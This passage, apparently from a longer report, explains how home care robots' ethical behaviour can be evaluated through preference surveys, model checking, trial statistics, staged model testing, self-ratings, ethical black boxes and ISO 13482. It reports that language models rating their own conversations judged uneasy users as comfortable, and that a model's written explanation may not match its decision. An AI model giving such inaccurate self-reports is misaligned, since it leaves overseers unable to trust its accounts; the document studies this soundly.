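A single score for agreement with people doesn't separate choices they merely like less from choices they reject, and owners would notice the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol voted for the participant's first choice in 41.0% of cases, for something the participant had marked as inappropriate in 11.7%, and for neither in 47.3%. If Edith would have liked a chat and the robot sits quietly beside her, she may hardly mind, but if it follows her into the bathroom, she may want to return it. A team should therefore test separately how often the robot does what people most want and how often it does something they reject.

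The two tests also need different pass marks. A robot with an 11.7% rejection rate that makes ten such decisions a day would do something unwelcome more than once a day. That might be tolerable if the unwelcome acts were badly timed greetings, but not if they included telling a son where his mother keeps her bank papers. When an act could cause serious harm or is irreversible, even a small minority's objection is a reason to reconsider it. For choices between harmless acts, the team can accept a low match at first and let the robot adapt to its owner.

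A robot could do well on a test for unwanted acts by doing very little, so the test has to count inaction as an act. Xu and colleagues include idleness and passive presence among their 18 behaviours.

### Which disagreements a designer can settle

A robot needs some default behaviour before it knows anything about its owner. The maker can reasonably choose the default when most people accept all the options, a mistake does little harm and the owner can easily change the setting. One example is whether the robot comments honestly or tactfully on an outfit. The maker could start with the average preference in a country, provided that one remark from the owner is enough to change it.

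Some disagreements shouldn't be settled by buyers' preferences alone. Doctors can judge the danger of an allergic reaction better than a majority of shoppers can. The law determines whether the robot must hand over a recording of an accident, and the maker should tell buyers about that instead of offering a setting called "loyalty". If a guest or neighbour would be harmed, the owner's preference can't be the only standard, because the other person never agreed to it.

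A default setting is a poor way to decide how the robot responds when the woman refuses help after a fall, because either mistake could be serious and she can hardly look for the setting while lying on the floor. The maker would have to ask her before the robot's fall detection starts. It should ask again a week later, since so many people in the home survey changed their first choice within one questionnaire. If her answers differ, the robot could tell her so and discuss a few examples with her, such as a bruised hip or a blow to the head, before it relies on either answer.

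## What a proof or a test score shows about a robot in a home

Suppose that when the robot asks again a week later, the woman still wants it to call for help if she falls and doesn't respond, and to leave her alone if she is lucid and refuses help. The maker writes this as a rule, proves that the robot's program follows it, and stages 300 falls in a test flat without a failure. Her daughter wants to know whether the robot will do the same in her mother's kitchen next winter.

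Engineers can reasonably disagree about how much of this evidence carries over to a home. A proof covers every situation in a model, but the model's builders may have left out something that matters, such as a rug that the robot gets stuck on. Trials use a real robot, but cover only the situations that the testers staged. A questionnaire records what people thought of a robot on one afternoon, whereas a home robot has to work with the same person for months while its maker keeps updating its software.

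### What a proved rule does with wrong inputs

Model checking can show that a SLEEC rule, such as the care robot's revised rule about falls, produces the required response whenever its inputs are correct. The inputs come from cameras, microphones and the software that interprets them. Suppose the robot detects 95% of falls, and correctly judges whether the person can respond 90% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the rule acts on correct inputs in

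0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

or 85.5% of falls. In 1,000 homes with two falls a year each, the robots would miss 100 falls and misjudge the person in another 190. The proof would still be valid, because the program would have followed its rule in every case.

Some of these errors do no harm. If a woman agrees to a call but the robot classifies her as unresponsive, the revised rule requires a call either way. The dangerous error is to classify an unconscious woman as responsive, perhaps because a voice on the radio said "no" just after the robot asked its question. The rule then forbids a call for a minute and doesn't require one afterwards.

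The assumption of independence makes little difference here, because with these two rates the share of falls with correct inputs must lie between 85% and 90%, however the errors overlap. Errors also tend to cluster, which matters more. A camera that can't see behind the sofa misses every fall there, and a robot with an average accuracy of 90% may still misjudge a woman whose speech has changed after a stroke nearly every time.

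### How much 300 clean trials can show

If a robot fails in a fraction p of cases, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a robot that fails in 1% of cases, the chance of getting through 300 trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 trials without a failure give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% on the failure rate, and n trials without a failure give a bound of about 3/n.

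| Clean trials | Failure rate they still allow | Failures this would mean at ten decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | One a day |
| 300 | 1% | One every ten days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | One every 100 days |
| 11,000 | 0.03% | About one a year |

The robot may be much better than the bound, but the trials can't show this. It might plausibly make ten decisions a day about something like whether to mention her health in front of a visitor, but falls are much rarer. For a woman who falls twice a year, a 1% failure rate means one failure in 50 years. She might accept that, but across 10,000 homes the same rate means 200 failures a year, which a regulator might not accept.

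The formula also assumes that each trial is an independent sample of the situations the robot will meet in use. If one actor falls on the same carpet 300 times, the trials provide little evidence about how the robot would handle a heavier person falling on kitchen tiles. Value alignment verification can check a robot's preferences with far fewer questions, but only because it assumes that the robot chooses consistently according to a reward function.

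A change of user weakens the evidence for the same reason. The woman in the flat may be smaller, quieter or slower to answer than the actors were, and she will change too. After two years, her hearing may be worse and she may therefore take longer to answer the robot's questions.

If a software update replaces the AI model that judges whether she is responsive, the results of the 300 trials no longer apply to her robot. The proof about the rule still holds as long as the rule and the program that applies it stay the same, but the 90% figure was measured on the old model. The new one might be right 97% of the time, or 80%. A maker that updates the model every month and repeats the trials each time would have to stage 3,600 falls a year. Refusing all updates isn't a good solution either, because some of them fix faults.

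### A proof about a robot in a furnished house

In *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification* (2016), Webster, Dixon and colleagues checked the decisions of Care-O-bot, a mobile robot with an arm and a tray. It worked in the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, an ordinary suburban house with more than 50 sensors on its furniture, doors and appliances. The robot chose its actions using 31 if-then rules, one of which lowered the tray whenever it was raised and empty.

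The researchers translated the rules into a formal model and added a simulated resident. Each hour from noon to nine in the evening, she could do one of six things, such as watching television, sending the robot to the kitchen or doing nothing. The researchers then used a model checker called SPIN to check four properties:

- If the resident tells the robot to go to the kitchen, it eventually goes there.
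- If she tells it to go to the sofa, it eventually goes there.
- If someone has been on the sofa for an hour with the television on, and the robot hasn't yet asked about watching television, it eventually comes over and asks.
- At 5 p.m., the robot registers that her medicine is due.

SPIN found no violations, but the properties are narrower than they sound. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a robot that set off for the kitchen two hours later would still satisfy the property. The medicine property concerns an entry in the robot's memory, and the spoken reminder would need a separate property. The researchers also assumed the sensors were completely accurate, so the proof doesn't cover an evening when the sofa's pressure sensor is stuck.

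The researchers knew that their simulated resident was too simple, so they improved her using a sensor log of someone who had lived in the house for about four and a half days. Copying the log into the model event by event made the model so large that they could check only the first 21 hours. They then let the resident choose freely among 26 activities, most of them from the log. Real activities can overlap, as when someone takes medicine during a meal, and allowing for this produced 133 combinations.

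All four properties held in every version. To check the instruction about the kitchen, SPIN explored about 302,000 states in ten seconds with the original resident, and 4.5 million states in nearly fifteen minutes with the overlapping activities. This is still quick, but the model contains one resident with four days of habits. It would have to be larger to include a husband who gave the robot contradictory instructions.

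Webster and colleagues describe their four properties as a small subset of the robot's requirements, enough for a proof of concept. A team can find others by starting with what might go wrong. For example, *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) covers the move from a hazard analysis to formal requirements for a robot that helps people dress, according to its subtitle.

### When proof, simulation and trials disagree

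Several of the same researchers had already planned to combine proof with other evidence. *Can you trust your robotic assistant?* (Amirabdollahian, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2013) outlined an approach using formal verification, simulation and evaluation with users. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) developed a version in which each method can expose mistakes in the others.

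The researchers tried it on BERT 2, a humanoid upper body in a Bristol laboratory that hands a person an object as part of a table-building task. The robot picks up the object, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person looks at the object, takes hold of it and pulls gently. BERT 2 lets go only if its sensors detect the person's gaze, the pull and a hand on the object. The researchers wanted at least 95% of handovers to succeed for a factory robot, or 60% for a research robot.

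| Evidence, in the order they obtained it | Successful handovers | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Proof with estimated sensor errors | Almost 100% | The model left out the possibility of dropping the object |
| Simulation | 80 of 100 | The simulated robot dropped it much more often than the real one |
| Trials with ten people | 88 of 100 | Two drops, seven undetected pulls and three errors in locating the hand |
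| Corrected simulation | 439 of 500 (87.8%) | The robot's software can crash |
| Corrected proof | 88.0% | The model now includes drops and crashes |

The proof needed more than better numbers. When the researchers entered the sensor errors from the trials, the result was still almost 100%, because the model let each sensor keep trying until it got the right answer. The measured errors applied to whole handovers, so the researchers changed the model to allow each sensor one reading per handover. They then added drops and crashes. The result is close to a simple product of the chances that the robot detects the pull, locates the hand, keeps its grip and doesn't crash:

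0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.88

The crash occurred once in 500 simulations and never in the 100 trials with the real robot. If the real robot crashed in one of every 500 handovers on average, there would be an 82% chance of seeing no crash in 100 trials. The crash may also occur only in the simulator, but the researchers kept it in the model as a precaution.

Another discrepancy came from the wording of a requirement. The robot had to hand over the object if the person was ready. It met this requirement in all 446 simulated cases that tested it, but failed in 10 of 98 cases with real people. The simulation's check used the sensor readings to determine whether a person was ready, so it could not detect a sensor error. The rule about falls has the same weakness if a team tests it only against the robot's classification of who is responsive.

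The methods also missed different things. Every volunteer was ready to take the object, so the trials provided no evidence about whether BERT 2 would hold on to it if someone wasn't ready. The proof and the simulation covered that case, but the formal model didn't represent speed. In 20 of 98 recordings from the trials, the robot broke a requirement to start at restricted speed, and the researchers recommended limiting its speed when it resets.

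The close agreement at the end is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had used the trial results to correct the simulation and the proof. With 88 successes in 100 trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 80% to 93%. That range is enough to conclude that BERT 2 met the research target and missed the factory one. Combining the methods mainly helped the team find a kind of failure they had left out, an unrealistic simulation and a possible crash.

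Eight of the ten volunteers had experience with robotics, and none had a disability that would affect the task. Each practised until they had completed three handovers in a row. The researchers traced all seven undetected pulls to people pulling more gently than usual. A woman with arthritis might pull that gently every time, and the 88% would then be a poor guide to how often BERT 2 would let go of her cup. Webster and colleagues warn that failure rates measured under one set of conditions may not hold under another.

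### Testing AI models in stages

Trials with people cost too much to repeat for every AI model a team might put in its robot. *How Should I Pick a Foundation Model for My Robot?* (Nichols, Markelius and Gunes, August 2026) proposes testing models in three stages, starting with the cheapest. The tests assess whether a model can hold a conversation, avoid harm such as encouraging dependency, stay in character as the robot, achieve the purpose of the session and suit the people it talks to.

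Their example is Haru, the robot from the museum workshop about children's secrets. Here it helps small groups of Japanese high-school students practise English. The team starts with 30 to 40 models that can run on consumer hardware.

The models first answer existing sets of written questions under the conditions they would have on the robot Haru, including a limit of about two seconds per reply. The limit matters because many published scores depend on long reasoning that would keep a student waiting. Collections such as RobotValues and InterSocialBench could supply some of the questions for a home robot. The models that do well then talk to simulated students, played by other language models. One of these students stays silent, and another language model judges whether the model being tested draws her into the conversation. Only one or two models are then tested on Haru, where the team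 can replay the simulated scenes through the robot's software before any real student meets it.

Nichols and colleagues wrote their proposal for a workshop and have no results yet. They found no public benchmark for testing character, purpose or suitability for the audience on a physical robot. They warn that language models tend to favour their own output when they act as judges, and they treat scores from these judges as provisional. A team that screens models by their written answers could also reject the one that would have done best on the robot. The proposal covers only conversation, so a maker would need other tests for whether a model can recognize a fall.

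The stages do offer a practical way to handle updates. A team can repeat the written tests for every new model, but it should keep one model throughout a study with students so that the results apply to a single system. The maker of a home robot can't keep the same model throughout the robot's life, which may be ten years. It could instead put each update through all the stages before sending it to homes.

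### Asking the robot how the conversation went

Once a robot is in a home, the easiest way to monitor its conversations would be to have the robot rate them, since it is present for all of them. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether such ratings match what people report.

Researchers gave five language models the transcripts of conversations between 25 older adults and a Furhat robot. Each model took the robot's role and rated how much the person seemed to enjoy the conversation, how satisfied and interested they seemed, and how strange the conversation felt. The researchers then correlated these ratings with the participants' own. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship.

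| What the models rated | Correlation with people's own ratings |
|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 0.46 to 0.72 |
| Interest | 0.34 to 0.67 |
| Satisfaction | 0.18 to 0.65 |
| Comfort (the reverse of strangeness) | −0.67 to −0.44 |

The better models judged engagement fairly well, but all five tended to give higher comfort ratings to people who had found the conversation stranger. Seven participants had enjoyed the conversation but found it very strange, and the models rated all seven as comfortable. The models gave consistent answers when the researchers repeated the questions, so a maker couldn't detect the problem by checking whether the ratings were stable.

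Lockwood and colleagues suggest that what people say reveals their enjoyment but often not their unease. They also ran a small pilot in which four members of their laboratory talked to a Nao robot that used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of them discussed souls and consciousness with it and rated strangeness 5, the maximum, but the robot rated it 1. The robot did lower its rating of another participant's enjoyment from 4 to 2 when that person said, "I don't want to talk to you."

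The result about comfort depends on a single question, whether it felt strange to talk to the robot. Somebody could find that strange without minding it. The conversations were also short and machine-translated from Swedish. But the models made the same mistake with invented English conversations, so the translation is less likely to be the cause.

If Edith's robot rated its own evenings with her, it might report high engagement while she was growing uneasy about how much it knew about her. Someone she trusts should therefore ask her occasionally how she feels about the robot, preferably when it is out of the room.

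### Records for an investigation

If the robot doesn't call after a fall, the maker needs to find out why. In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) drafted an open standard for a recorder like the ones in aircraft. This *ethical black box* stores the robot's sensor data, motor commands and decisions, each with its date and time. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect how the robot behaves. When the memory is full, new records replace the oldest.

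With such a record, an investigator could see whether the robot missed the fall, wrongly judged that the woman was responsive, or correctly followed a rule that didn't require a call.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that the box should also record the robot's ethical reasoning in the moments before an accident. The draft standard, however, makes the sensor readings, the code for a decision and the reason for it optional, so a maker could follow the draft and still leave an investigator with little information. A recorded reason can also mislead an investigator if it comes from a language model, because the model's written explanation may not match what produced the decision.

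The recorder overwrites old data, so somebody has to copy the record soon after an incident. If the box holds a week of data and the daughter hears about the fall after ten days, the evidence is gone. A fall the robot missed also won't be logged as a fall, so the investigator has to learn from the woman when it happened. The draft allows for pictures and sound, which would help the investigator work out what happened but would also record her private life at home. The maker should agree with her beforehand who may open the record.

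### What ISO 13482 covers

A buyer may also see a safety standard cited in the robot's brochure. *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), known as ISO 13482, sets requirements for safe design, protective measures and information for users. It covers in particular mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them. Designers have to eliminate the hazards it describes or reduce the risks to an acceptable level. ISO, the international standards organization, doesn't certify robots, but a maker can hire a certification body to assess a robot against the standard.

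The 2014 edition was still current in June 2026, when the final draft of a second edition was awaiting approval. ISO registered this draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, in July 2025. Its broader title covers service robots in personal and commercial use. The draft considers the conditions for physical contact between people and robots, and it excludes industrial and medical robots.

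A certificate under ISO 13482 is useful evidence that a robot strong enough to help somebody out of a chair is unlikely to crush her hand. It doesn't establish that the robot is a good friend, or that it should respect her refusal of an ambulance. A talking device that stays on a table may not fit any of the three main types of robot in the standard's 2014 edition. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most of them also concentrated on physical safety, with less attention to cybersecurity, standards and ethical or social questions.

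### What each method offers and costs

To answer the daughter's question, a maker will need several methods, and it should tell her which parts of the answer each one supports.

| Method | What it can establish | What it can't establish | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Every behaviour in the model satisfies the stated properties | That the sensors are accurate, or that the model matches the home | Specialists' time to build the model, then often only seconds or minutes of computing |
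| Simulation | How the robot's software handles hundreds of varied situations | Real failure rates, unless somebody has measured the real robot | Building the simulator, then about a minute per run for BERT 2 |
| Physical trials | Failure rates for the people, rooms and software in the trials | Very rare failures, or rates for other users and later software | Staff, volunteers and a robot, with about 300 clean trials to rule out a failure rate above 1% |
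| Question sets for AI models | How closely a model's answers match people's answers or other labels | Whether the robot will recognize the situation and act in time | Little to repeat for each new model, once people have supplied or checked the labels |
| Value alignment verification | That a robot's choices match a given reward function, under strict assumptions | That the reward function captures what the person values | Few questions, but the tester needs access to the robot's preferences |
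| The robot's own ratings | Roughly whether people enjoyed a conversation | Whether they felt uneasy without saying so | Almost nothing per conversation |
| Interviews with the household | What people want, and whether they accept what the robot has done | How the robot will behave next time | Hours of people's time, repeated as their wishes change |
| Ethical black box | What the robot sensed and did before a known incident, if the maker records it | How often the robot misses things that nobody reports | Storage, and some of the household's privacy |
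| Certification under ISO 13482 | That an assessor judged the robot to meet the standard's safety requirements | That its values or its role suit the owner | Engineering work and an assessor's fee, with further checks if the design changes |
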